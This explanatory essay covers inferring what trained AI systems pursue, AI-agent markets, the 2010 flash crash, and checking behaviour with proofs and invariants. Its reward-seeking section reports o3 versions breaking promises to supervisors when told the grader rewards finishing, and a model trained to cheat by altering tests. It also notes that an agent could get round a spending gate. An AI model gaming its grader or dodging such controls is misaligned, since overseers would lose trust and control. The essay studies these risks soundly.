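These researchers knew, at least in outline, what OpenAI had trained the models to do. When nobody knows a system's objective, researchers can try to infer it from the system's behaviour. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned more. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to recover the reward from the behaviour. But in 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out that a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, since no action is then better than another.

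Suppose a robot comes to the same fork many times and turns right on 90% of them. Let r be the extra reward it gets from turning right, and let β measure how reliably it chooses the option with more reward. A standard model of imperfect choice gives

odds of turning right = e^(βr).

The odds are 9 to 1, so βr = ln 9, or about 2.2. Many pairs of values have that product.

| Extra reward for right (r) | Reliability (β) | What the robot is like |
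|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 1 | It mildly prefers right and chooses fairly reliably |
| 22 | 0.1 | It strongly prefers right but chooses carelessly |
| −2.2 | −1 | It prefers left but tends to choose what it likes less |

Watching the robot for longer would measure the 90% more exactly, but would never separate r from β.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't exclude the last row, even though it looks absurd. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved this in 2018. They divided an explanation of behaviour into a reward and a *planner*, the procedure that turns the reward into actions. Anyone who has the shortest pair that produces some behaviour can work out the behaviour and use it to construct a trivial pair. In the trivial pair, the reward is 1 for doing exactly what the system does and 0 for anything else, and the planner always takes the action with the highest reward. This pair is longer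 than the shortest one by at most a fixed amount, whatever the behaviour. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner seek the lowest reward gives another pair of about the same length.

So length alone doesn't let us reject the theory that a chess champion wants to lose and is as bad as possible at losing. To reject it, we have to assume something about how competent the champion is, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't get that assumption from the behaviour or from a preference for simplicity. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, usually with good reason, but the assumptions are harder to justify for an unfamiliar kind of system.

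Goals can also emerge and shift as the environment changes, even while we're trying to infer them. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, gives this as one reason the rewards behind real-world behaviour are hard to identify.

### When training rewards one goal and produces another

Engineers who train a network know exactly what they rewarded, but they may not know what it learned to pursue. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the trained agent often ran past it to the end of the level. The agent could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, so it was competently pursuing something other than the coin.

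Every training level gave the same reward to an agent that sought the coin and one that ran to the right, so the outcome depended on which behaviour was easier for the network to learn. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels, agents ran right and ignored the coin much less often.

In another of their games, agents earned rewards by opening chests with keys. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys were plentiful, the agents kept collecting more than they could use, because they had learned to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself rather than as a means of opening chests.

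People can also confuse means with ends when they design a reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often combine what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. A system that pursues such a reward perfectly may still not do what its designers wanted.

### Does a trained model follow its grader?

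Moving the coin was enough to separate the two goals in CoinRun, but separating goals is harder with language models. During reinforcement learning, a *grader*, often an automatic set of tests, scores each answer. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to do what they want behaves exactly like one that tries to satisfy the grader.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separates these goals by changing what a model has learned about its grader.

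1. Generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, which describe a world where the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty.
2. Train one copy of the model on these documents. Train another copy on documents in which the two preferences are the other way round.
3. Give both copies a programming task that they can finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor, and compare how often they break it.

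The documents have to describe both preferences. In earlier trials, they described only one. When they stated that EU law favoured a certain coding style, a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership inferred that the leadership must favour it too, and adopted it.

The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run, which didn't include safety training.

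| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what the documents had taught it about the grader. The researchers also tested trivial preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader on average. When the documents described a conflict that didn't involve the grader, such as one between users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little over the run. This suggests that later versions weren't simply more responsive to any documents.

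A further check used a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The training had led the model to cheat by altering the tests. In one comparison of coding styles, reversing the grader's preference shifted the cheating model's choices by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

The experiment helps with the problem of the robot at the fork because it changes the information behind a choice instead of recording more choices. It still relies on an assumption about the planner, that the model absorbs the documents and acts on them. It also can't distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its weights. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that seeking reward is one of a family of motivations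 that would do equally well in training.

All the o3 results come from a single training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect didn't appear. Højmark and colleagues had warned that their method took a lot of adjustment, and that a negative result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents didn't work well. The evidence so far shows that a model can come to follow its grader during reinforcement learning, but not that models generally do.

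### Which strategies spread during training

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several organisations, examines why some traits of a model become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that cause this.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) does something similar with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, the equation is

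change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / average of w,

where z is the trait and w is the number of offspring, which we can take here to be the reward. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a mathematics problem and begins 50 of them by restating the question. Of those 50, 40 are correct, compared with 20 of the others. Each correct attempt earns 1 and the rest earn 0. The covariance is 0.1 and the average reward is 0.6, so the proportion of attempts that restate the question rises by about 17 percentage points, from 50% to 67%.

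The result is the same whether restating the question caused the successes or only accompanied something else that did. A habit that contributes nothing can therefore spread along with a useful one. When the researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems and tracked three of its internal features, each feature's initial correlation with reward predicted the direction in which it changed but not by how much.

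The starting point also matters, so two models trained on the same reward can end up with different strategies. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), how a behaviour changes during reinforcement learning can be predicted more accurately by considering both how often it occurred beforehand and its advantage under the reward. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction π of attempts and has an average advantage A, each round of training strengthens it by an amount proportional to π × A. A behaviour that occurs in half of all attempts therefore gains 50 times as much per round as an equally advantageous one that occurs in 1%. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* likewise describes how strategies common at the start can become entrenched.

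Training a model on varied tasks may favour reward-seeking. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts spread evenly over ten games, each with its own trick. Training can reinforce each trick in only 100 attempts, but it can reinforce "work out what the grader rewards" in all 1,000. *Physics of RL* explores this idea with a simple mathematical model. In this model, enough variety can make such reasoning take over even if it is very rare at first, though the rarer it is, the more variety is needed.

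In CoinRun, putting the coin in different places helped because it made running to the right a poor way to earn reward. But more variety can't do the same for seeking the grader's approval, because the grader scores every task. Seeking approval and doing what the developers want would lead to different behaviour only on tasks where the grader rewards something the developers don't want, and training on those tasks would reinforce seeking approval.

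If these accounts are right, the reward alone doesn't determine which objective a model follows. We also need to know which strategies it started with and how varied its training was. Such differences might explain why o3 and Olmo 3 gave different results, though nobody has tested that.

### When is the objective a good guide?

Explaining a system by its objective works best when the system is very good at achieving it. Computers have worked out the result of perfect play from every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, so if both players play perfectly, anyone can look up how the game will end. A beginner has the same objective, but knowing it doesn't help much in predicting whether she will win from a winning position. For systems in between, we also need to know their limits, which McCoy and colleagues took into account when they predicted GPT-4's errors.

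We also need good evidence of what the objective is. For a conventional chess program, an engineer can read the code that scores positions. For a trained network, the reward is only evidence of what it may have learned to pursue. (Economists face a similar problem when they treat firms as seeking profit.)

Getting the objective wrong may not matter under training conditions. In a game where the coin is always at the end of the level, "the agent seeks the coin" and "the agent runs to the right" make the same predictions. Even years of successful predictions would give no reason to trust either explanation once somebody moves the coin. Before relying on an explanation in new conditions, we should list the other objectives that fit the training equally well and test the system where they predict different behaviour. For a model that may be trying to satisfy its grader, the most important situation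 to test is one where it has learned that nobody is grading it, but this is difficult to stage.

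## Would an economy run by AI agents have no shortcut?

Economists can often explain why a price rose without being able to predict how high it would go. Friedrich Hayek defended this kind of knowledge in *The Theory of Complex Phenomena* (1964), calling it an explanation of the principle rather than the detail. If AI agents did most of the buying, selling and managing, nobody could predict every detail of the economy either, but some events could be easier to explain than they are now.

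### Explaining the principle

Suppose a frost destroys a fifth of the world's coffee crop. An economist can predict that coffee will cost more, that some people will switch to tea, and that growers elsewhere will plant more coffee. To calculate the new price, she would need to know how much every buyer would buy and every seller would sell at every price. The economist Vilfredo Pareto counted the unknowns for just 100 people and 700 goods. He found 70,000 quantities (how much of each good each person gets) and 699 prices, with the last good serving as money. Pareto didn't expect anyone to collect the data and solve the 70,699 equations. Hayek likewise thought such equations were useful for describing the general pattern of prices.

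An explanation of the principle can still be tested. If a government caps the price of coffee after the frost, the theory predicts shortages, so fully stocked shops would count against it. But the theory rules out fewer outcomes than a formula for the price would.

Hayek saw the obstacle as missing knowledge, since the relevant facts are scattered among millions of people. According to complexity theory, the calculation may also be infeasible even for someone who has all the facts.

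### Finding prices that clear the market

A market is in *equilibrium* when every buyer gets the best bundle of goods she can afford and the supply of each good equals the demand. If markets reliably reached equilibrium, calculating it could be a shortcut, because an economist could work out the outcome without following the haggling.

In general, finding an equilibrium is *PPAD-complete*. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, for the same reason that a railway line with a start must have an end. Imagine a huge number of stations, each with at most one track leading in and one leading out, and suppose we know a station where a line starts. We can use a short program to find which stations any given station connects to, but there may be exponentially many stations, so following the line to its end could take longer than the age of the universe. A problem in PPAD is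 PPAD-complete if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. Most theorists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

*Settling the Complexity of Arrow-Debreu Equilibria in Markets with Additively Separable Utilities* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2009) proved this for markets where people bring goods to trade, even if their preferences are simple. For example, a buyer might get 3 points of benefit from each of her first two kilos of apples and 1 point from each further kilo, with her total benefit being the sum of her points across all goods.

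Approximate answers don't necessarily help. In *Constant Inapproximability for Fisher Markets*, Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues (2026) studied markets where each buyer has a fixed budget. They proved that finding prices that match supply and demand for every good is PPAD-complete, even when the match can be off by any fixed margin below 1/11 of the supply (about 9%). They note that later work raised this limit to 1/9.

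Their proof builds a market that works like a logic circuit, with a high or low price standing for 1 or 0. For example, a buyer with £10 might always buy one bag of salt and spend the rest on sugar. If there is only one bag of sugar and nobody else wants it, its price will be whatever she has left, which is £1 when salt costs £9 and £9 when salt costs £1. Her purchases reverse the signal, as a NOT gate does.

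Real markets weren't designed to be circuits. Fast methods exist for markets with a small, fixed number of goods, and for markets where a rise in one good's price never reduces the demand for another. The salt buyer's behaviour violates the second condition. The 9% result also still requires every buyer to choose exactly the best bundle. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) lets buyers choose slightly worse ones, which is more realistic because few shoppers choose perfectly. For a fixed margin of error in those choices, its proof that the problem is hard depends on an unproved conjecture.

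The hardness results also cast doubt on whether markets reach equilibrium at all. The computer scientist Kamal Jain said, "If your laptop cannot find it, neither can the market." A related result concerns *Nash equilibrium*, a situation in a game where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proves that no way of adjusting strategies that meets a few minimal conditions leads to Nash equilibrium in every game. So even players who keep improving their strategies may never settle down, and an economist who calculated the equilibrium correctly could still be wrong about what people do.

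### Trade without a central calculation

*The Complexity of Exchange* (Axtell, 1999) argues that real markets solve an easier problem. People meet in pairs and trade whenever both would benefit. Axtell proves that the number of meetings needed before trading settles is proportional to AN², where A is the number of people and N the number of goods, so doubling the number of people only doubles the number of meetings. A million people trading a thousand goods would need about a trillion meetings, ignoring a constant factor, but many of these can happen at the same time.

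The traders have an easier problem because they don't have to reach one particular outcome. They stop at any point where no further trade would benefit both sides, and there are usually many such points. As a result, according to the published version (Axtell 2005), different pairs pay different prices for the same thing, wealth shifts between people along the way, and the outcome depends on the path trading takes.

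Hayek's distinction applies here too. We can prove that trading will settle and estimate how long that will take. But the obvious way to find out who ends up with what is to follow the trades, and Axtell's theorem doesn't provide a faster one.

### Are societies harder to shortcut than gases?

In *More complex complexity*, Beckage, Kauffman and colleagues argue that irreducibility comes in three orders. In physical systems, the rules and the possible states of each part are fixed. In living systems, evolution changes both. Feathers, which may first have kept dinosaurs warm, later helped birds fly. In human societies, people also notice new possibilities and act on them. For example, somebody imagined linking computers together, and the resulting internet made social networks possible. Beckage and colleagues therefore expect coarse-graining to lose the most information in societies and the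 least in physical systems.

This claim is mathematically doubtful. The Game of Life has fixed rules, yet a program running in it can rewrite its own instructions, so changing rules can arise within a system of the first order. Beckage and colleagues also assert without proof that no algorithm could list all the uses of a biological trait, and they don't measure how much information coarse-graining loses in each kind of system.

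Their practical point is better. Anyone who coarse-grains an economy has to decide which quantities to track, and an economist in 1980 could not have included spending on phone apps. AI agents that invented new products and contracts would cause the same problem, whether or not they were conscious.

But some facts about societies are easy to predict. If each of a life insurer's million customers has a 1% chance of dying this year, the insurer can expect 10,000 deaths and will usually be within 200 of the true number. It doesn't need to know anything about the customers' plans. The prediction works because most deaths are independent of each other, so it fails in an epidemic.

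### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered almost completely in the next fifteen (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016, *The Flash Crash*). No news about companies or the economy could explain it. Some shares traded for $1 and others for more than $100,000 (Schiffrin, 2025, *The SEC Must Not Kill The CAT*).

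Two American regulators, the SEC (for shares) and the CFTC (for futures), published their final explanation on 30 September, 147 days after the crash. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it.

1. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are bets on the level of the share market. They were worth about $4.1 billion.
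2. The program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
3. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts at first, then began to sell.
4. By 2:45:28, orders to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. The exchange's computers automatically stopped trading for five seconds, and the price then steadied.
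5. In other markets, over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

The 9% rule made matters worse. If traders exchanged 100,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell 9,000 in the next, even if the traders were only passing the same contracts back and forth. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* covered the official findings, which included such "hot potato" trading. In 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their total holdings.

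In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his house near Heathrow Airport. American prosecutors accused him of *spoofing*, which means placing orders to move the price, with no intention of trading. Nautilus reported that the CFTC alleged in its complaint that he had "directly contributed" to the 2010 flash crash. He faced 22 criminal counts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing, and his lawyers at Dechert (2020) report that the judge sentenced him to the four months he had already served, plus a year of home confinement.

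His guilty plea didn't settle what caused the crash. Aldrich and colleagues had studied the trading millisecond by millisecond and judged it "highly unlikely" that his orders caused the crash, Fortune (2016) reported. Others disputed the mutual fund's role. Kirilenko and colleagues report that the data company Nanex claimed the fund's program never placed orders meant to execute immediately, while two researchers found that half its orders were of that kind. Kirilenko and colleagues also found that high-frequency traders kept trading in their usual pattern as prices fell, which suggests that the crash didn't require unusual behaviour from them.

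### What did the investigators lack?

Irreducibility can't account for the 147 days. A system without a shortcut is hard to predict, but replaying it afterwards takes no longer than the original run. The exchange matched E-mini orders by a simple rule, taking the best price first and, at the same price, the earliest order. Anyone with a complete list of the orders could have rerun the market on a computer in no more time than the crash took.

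Much of the delay came from missing records. The shares traded on many exchanges, and the SEC had to ask them for data, The Fiscal Times reported. According to a later statement by an SEC commissioner, staff gathered prices, times and volumes for over 19 billion shares in the first ten days, but such data don't identify who placed each order. The futures trades were easier to investigate because they all took place on one exchange, and the CFTC could get records of every transaction and the accounts involved.

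But complete records weren't enough to reveal the spoofing. Sarao's orders had passed through the exchange's computers in 2010, five years before his arrest. According to BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending*, investigators knew little about such tricks until he taught them how to recognise manipulation, and the government then reprogrammed its detection software.

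Secrecy matters most for the remaining dispute, which is whether the crash would have happened without the fund's program or without Sarao's orders. The answer depends on how everyone else's trading programs would have responded. Records of what those programs did aren't enough to determine this, and their owners kept the code confidential. Even the account records were so sensitive that Kirilenko and colleagues could publish results only for groups of traders. With the code, investigators could have simulated the afternoon many times with and without each suspected cause, as climate scientists do for heatwaves, though they still couldn't have rerun the human traders' decisions.

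### Markets of AI agents

The share of the economy that AI agents already conduct depends on what counts as an agent. By common estimates, high-frequency trading programs accounted for about half of American share trading in 2010, but each does a narrow job. Agents based on language models can search, negotiate and pay. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes how companies had introduced agents that shop on ordinary websites and agents that answer customers' questions. Developers of both kinds generally assumed that the other party would be human. Google had also worked with over 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, to develop a system for payments by agents.

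Bansal and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built an artificial market to study what happens when AI agents act for both customers and businesses. Its larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent might have to find a restaurant that sold a certain dish and had live music. It could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay. A purchase that met every requirement was worth twice the usual price of the items, and any other purchase was worth nothing. If a meal usually cost $20, buying the right one for $18 scored 22 (40 − 18), and buying the wrong one for $15 scored −15.

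When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total score, but they did worse when they had to search for themselves. Raising the number of search results from three to 100 lowered the total score by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (with little time to reason) and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

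Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received. When the researchers varied the order in which offers arrived, agents accepted the first one 60% to 100% of the time. GPT-4.1 showed the weakest preference, choosing the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%.

Anyone who knows about this bias toward the first offer has a shortcut, because they can usually predict the winner without reading the negotiations. But they need to know which offer will arrive first, and in a busy market that could depend on tiny, unpredictable network delays.

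The agents in these experiments didn't learn from one purchase to the next, and newer models may behave differently. Small changes in instructions can matter too. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that language models setting prices for rival firms came to charge more than the competitive price without being told to collude, and that seemingly harmless changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

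### What would make an AI economy harder to foresee?

In the strict sense, an AI economy would have no general shortcut, because its agents could run any program. For example, two agents could agree that one will pay the other $1,000 if the centre cell in row 1,000,000 of Rule 30 is black. As far as anyone knows, predicting who will win takes as much work as running the rule. But people with computers can make the same bet today, so this doesn't distinguish an AI economy from a human one. The bet also doesn't change how much money the two agents have in total.

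A more serious worry is that many agents may be copies of the same model. Suppose 10,000 agents each have a 1% chance of deciding to sell their shares in the next hour. If they decide independently, about 100 will sell, and the number will almost never exceed 130. If they are identical, see the same news and make no random choices of their own, there is a 99% chance that none will sell and a 1% chance that all 10,000 will. The average is still 100, but the insurer's method no longer works.

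Agents that try to predict each other can make this worse. The economist Brian Arthur described the problem in 1994 with a bar that is pleasant if no more than 60 of 100 regulars go. If they all use the same forecast and it predicts a quiet night, everyone goes and the forecast is wrong. When Arthur simulated people with many different forecasting methods, attendance averaged about 60. Identical agents could lose that stability unless each chose partly at random.

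On the other hand, copies of one model are easier to study than a million different people. If most agents use the same model, researchers can test how it responds to a fall in prices before one happens. They would also have to test many copies together, since a model that behaves sensibly alone may not do so when it interacts with other copies.

### What would make it easier to explain?

In Microsoft's market, every search, message, offer and payment passed through a central system that could record it. Most human bargaining leaves no such record. Investigators could also rerun the agents from saved copies with one thing changed, such as the order of the offers. Such reruns would help answer the kind of question that nobody could settle about the flash crash.

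To rerun such a market, regulators would need the exact version of each model, its instructions and everything it had seen. Rival companies would hold much of this information and have reasons to keep it secret. Rerunning a market of a million agents a hundred times would also take a hundred times the original computation. After the flash crash, the SEC ordered the creation of the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single record of trading across American share markets. In October 2025 Schiffrin, who works for the campaign group Better Markets, was arguing against abolishing it, so regulators can't count on having even ordinary trading records.

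Some explanations don't require knowing the agents' reasons. Every contract sold has a buyer. Between 2:32 and 2:45 on the day of the flash crash, the fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the middlemen, including the high-frequency traders, never held more than 6,000 between them. So most of the 35,000 must have gone to other buyers, however the trading programs worked.

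The rules of a market can explain a lot too. *Testing the Hayek hypothesis* presents a theorem that, under certain conditions, two active buyers and two active sellers are enough to produce a competitive outcome. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested computer traders that made random bids but could not trade at a loss. These traders captured nearly all the possible gains from trade, so the efficiency came mostly from the rules of the market. The same may be true of some markets of AI agents, even if the agents are hard to understand. But capable agents might look for loopholes in the rules, unlike random traders.

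### Losing influence over the economy

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power. Part of the argument is economic.

1. The economy serves people largely because it depends on them. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70% of output.
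2. As AI becomes able to do most jobs, competition pushes firms to replace workers, and to reduce human oversight because it slows them down.
3. People earn and decide less, so firms have less reason to make what people want.
4. Those who benefit use their wealth to influence governments and culture, which makes the change hard to reverse.

This could happen while people grow richer. If an economy became ten times larger while people's share of spending fell from 90% to 18%, people could buy twice as much as before but would direct less than a fifth of what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a worse case, in which people can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them.

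*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption is open to question. If millions of people lost their incomes, for example, many firms would lose their customers, and voters might demand limits on AI long before they lost the power to impose them. Kulveit and colleagues would reply by pointing to their fourth step, but the strength of that effect is a matter of judgement.

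Kulveit and colleagues add that an AI-run economy might become too fast and complex for people to understand, which would prevent them from making informed decisions or regulating it effectively. Their main argument doesn't depend on irreducibility, though irreducibility might seem to support this point. An economy could be perfectly predictable and still leave people with no income. People also aren't necessarily powerless in an economy they don't understand. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of coffee, which reaches the shops through the work of countless people. Hardly any customer could describe the whole process, but they get their coffee because they have money to spend.

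Irreducibility matters more when people try to correct the economy's course. If there is no shortcut, a government can't always calculate what a new law will do before passing it. It can still act, watch the results and adjust, as central banks do when they raise interest rates because prices are rising too fast. This works only if people can respond before the damage is done. A change in interest rates can take more than a year to have its full effect, while the flash crash took four and a half minutes, and the response that came in time was an automatic five-second pause in trading.

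## Can behaviour that has no short explanation still be checked or bounded?

People can often check or limit behaviour that they can't explain. During the flash crash, a fixed rule paused trading for five seconds, and it worked without anyone needing to know why prices were falling.

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to decide on loans. An auditor might want to confirm that the approved network, and not a cheaper substitute, produced a particular refusal. She might want to prove that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal, for any applicant. Or she might want to understand why the network refuses the people it does. The first two give *assurance*, or good grounds for believing a stated claim. Understanding also lets her answer questions nobody stated in advance, such as what the applicant would have to change. Assurance can come without understanding, as it did in November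 2026, when a computer checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone could say why the theorem is true.

### Checking a computation without repeating it

A *succinct proof* lets someone check that a machine did a long computation correctly, in far less time than it would take to repeat it. Many of these proofs rely on the *sum-check protocol*, which dates from the early 1990s. Suppose an untrusted computer, the *prover*, has to add up h(x, y) = x + 2y + 3xy over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1. The true total is 0 + 1 + 2 + 6 = 9, but the prover claims it is 10.

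1. The checker asks for the sum over y alone, as a formula in x. The honest formula is 5x + 2, which gives 2 and 7 for the two values of x, or 9 in total. To defend its claim of 10, the prover has to send a false formula, such as 6x + 2.
2. The checker picks a random x, say 100. The false formula gives 602, so the prover now has to defend the claim that h(100, 0) + h(100, 1) = 602. The true sum is 502.
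3. The prover sends another false formula, 302y + 150, for h(100, y). The checker picks a random y, say 7, and gets 2,264.
4. The checker works out h(100, 7) directly. It is 2,214, so the prover lied.

Two different straight lines meet at most once, so in each round a cheating prover goes undetected only if the checker happens to pick the value where the false line meets the true one. Real systems pick from numbers up to 77 digits long, which makes such a match practically impossible. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a trillion terms takes about 40 rounds.

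In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum extended this to whole computations with a method known as GKR. The method arranges a computation's additions and multiplications in layers and writes each layer's values as sums over the layer before. The sum-check protocol turns a claim about the output into a claim about the previous layer, and repeats this until the claim is about the input, which the checker already knows. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) explains that the checker's work grows in proportion to the number of layers and the length of the input, but only logarithmically with the total number of operations.

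Computing the centre cell of row 1,000,000 in Rule 30 would take about a million layers and a trillion cell updates. By a rough estimate, checking a GKR proof of the cell's colour would take about a thousandth of the work of running the rule. The prover still has to run the rule and then do extra work to make the proof, so this isn't the kind of shortcut that irreducibility rules out. But only one party has to do the long computation, and everyone else can check the result with much less work and without trusting that party.

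### Proofs of neural network inference

A company that sells access to a language model could secretly run a cheaper one. Customers can't check by rerunning the model if its weights are secret, but the company can publish a *commitment*, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. It can then attach to each answer a proof that the committed weights produced it.

The figures below come from different machines, so they give only a rough idea of the computing resources required. The figures for GPT-2 and the image classifier VGG16 are from *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026), and those for Llama 2 7B are from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

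| Network | Time to make the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, one image | 21 seconds | about 1 millisecond |
| GPT-2 (124 million weights), 64 tokens | 31 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Llama 2 7B (7 billion weights) | 388 seconds | 2.4 seconds |

An earlier system took 148 seconds for the same GPT-2 proof. Sanjaya and colleagues reduced this time by splitting the network into 12 parts and proving them in parallel. Proofs take longer for larger models, and *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 104 seconds for the smallest GPT-2 with 16 tokens of text and 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large, which has about six times as many weights.

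Running GPT-2 on the 64 tokens took less than 0.1 seconds, so checking the proof was slower than rerunning the model. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) found the same for a single transformer block, where checking the proof took 0.18 seconds and recomputing the block took 0.09. The advantage of succinct proofs grows with the size of the computation, and these are too small to benefit. At this scale, a proof is useful mainly because the customer doesn't have the weights and so can't rerun the model.

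*DiFR* (2025) cites a much more pessimistic estimate for a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights: 23 days to make the commitments and 18 days to make the proofs. But this estimate multiplies the time for one pass through the model by 2,000. A company can reuse its commitment to the weights, as *zkLLMPoT* (2026) notes for proofs of training. One pass over the finished answer gives the model's probabilities for every token in it, so a single proof could cover them all. Even so, proving takes hundreds of times longer than running the model, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls these systems early-stage infrastructure.

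The proofs also use whole-number arithmetic, so they concern a rounded version of the network. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extended GKR so that a proof can instead show that an answer is close to the exact one. Either kind of proof shows only that the network produced the answer, not that the answer is true or the decision fair.

### A limit that holds whatever the agent does

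An *invariant* is a statement that is true at the start and that no step can make false, so it stays true. Suppose an AI agent has £1,000 to spend, and every payment passes through a small program, called the gate, that stores the remaining budget R.

1. The agent asks to pay an amount a.
2. If a is more than zero and at most R, the gate makes the payment and subtracts a from R.
3. Otherwise, the gate refuses and changes nothing.

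The invariant is that R, the remaining budget, is never negative and that the total paid plus R equals £1,000. It holds at the start, when the total paid is zero and R is £1,000. Each payment moves its amount from R to the total paid, and R can't become negative because no payment can exceed R. A refused payment changes neither number. So the agent can never spend more than £1,000. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its payments, so it holds for a language model, a market of a million agents, or a program that reads its payments off the centre column of Rule 30.

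The proof depends on details of the gate. If the gate allowed negative amounts, the agent could ask to pay −£500, which would raise R to £1,500 without bringing in any money. If the gate handled two requests at once, it could check both against the same £1,000 and approve them even if their total was higher. The agent might also bypass the gate, for example by persuading a person to pay or by signing a contract that creates a debt. The proof also doesn't rule out the agent wasting the whole £1,000.

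Engineers have proved invariants for much larger programs. The core of the seL4 operating system has about 10,000 lines of code, and its designers wrote it with proof in mind. The original proof was about 20 times as long as the code and took years of work. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) applies language models to proving theorems about seL4, which could reduce the work such proofs require.

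### What can verifiers prove about a network itself?

Some properties depend on the network's own calculations, so a gate can't guarantee them. A *neural network verifier* takes a network, a range of inputs and a forbidden kind of output. It tries to prove that no input in the range produces such an output, or to find an input that does.

The simplest method calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) give an example of a network with three inputs and two classes. They fix two inputs at 1 and let the third vary from 0 to 1. Calculating the ranges layer by layer, they find that the score for class 1 stays between 15 and 22 and the score for class 2 between 46 and 55. This single calculation shows that the network's output is class 2 for all of the infinitely many values the third input can take.

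In bigger networks the ranges are often too wide to settle the question. The verifier then splits the problem, for example into one case where a certain neuron is on and another where it is off, and checks each separately. A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, so the method works only if it can rule out huge numbers of them together. The problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast for every network.

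*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how far verifiers had progressed by July 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

| Network | Weights | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Advice obeys given rules in a range of situations | 139 proved, 47 refuted |
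| Controllers for simple machines | 1,000–4,000 | The system never leaves a set of safe states | 6 proved, 6 refuted |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to some or all pixels don't change the label | 18 proved |
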